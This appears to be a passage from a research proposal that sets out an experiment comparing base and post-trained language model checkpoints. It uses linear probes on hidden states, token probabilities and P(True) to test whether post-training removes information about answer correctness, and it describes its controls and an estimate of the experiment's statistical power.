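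1. Collect answers to the same questions from the base model and the final tuned model, and mix them. Every checkpoint then rates the same answers, and neither model has the advantage of rating only its own.
2. Record each checkpoint's token probabilities, P(True) and hidden states for every answer.
3. Fit the same small linear classifier to each checkpoint's hidden states, using the same 20, 300 or 3,000 labelled answers.
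4. Measure AUROC on kinds of task that the labelled answers didn't include.

Two controls would show how much a classifier learns from the labels themselves. The first is a classifier trained on shuffled labels. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) used a similar control, comparing a Gemma 3 4B fine-tuned to state its confidence with a copy trained on shuffled targets. The second is a classifier whose only input is an unrelated small model's hidden states for the question. Its AUROC would measure how well a classifier could do just by learning which topics are hard.

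If the information survives, the tuned model's classifier should match the base model's with few labels and on unfamiliar tasks. If post-training destroyed part of it, the tuned model should still do worse on unfamiliar tasks, even with 3,000 labels. If it catches up only on tasks in the training data, that would suggest the labels added new information. If the base model's AUROC is close to 0.5 by every measure, post-training had little information to destroy.

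Post-training can add knowledge that helps a model recognize mistakes, so the base model sets an upper limit only for what pretraining taught. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers per task, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.01, so the experiment could reliably detect a drop in AUROC of 0.04 or more.
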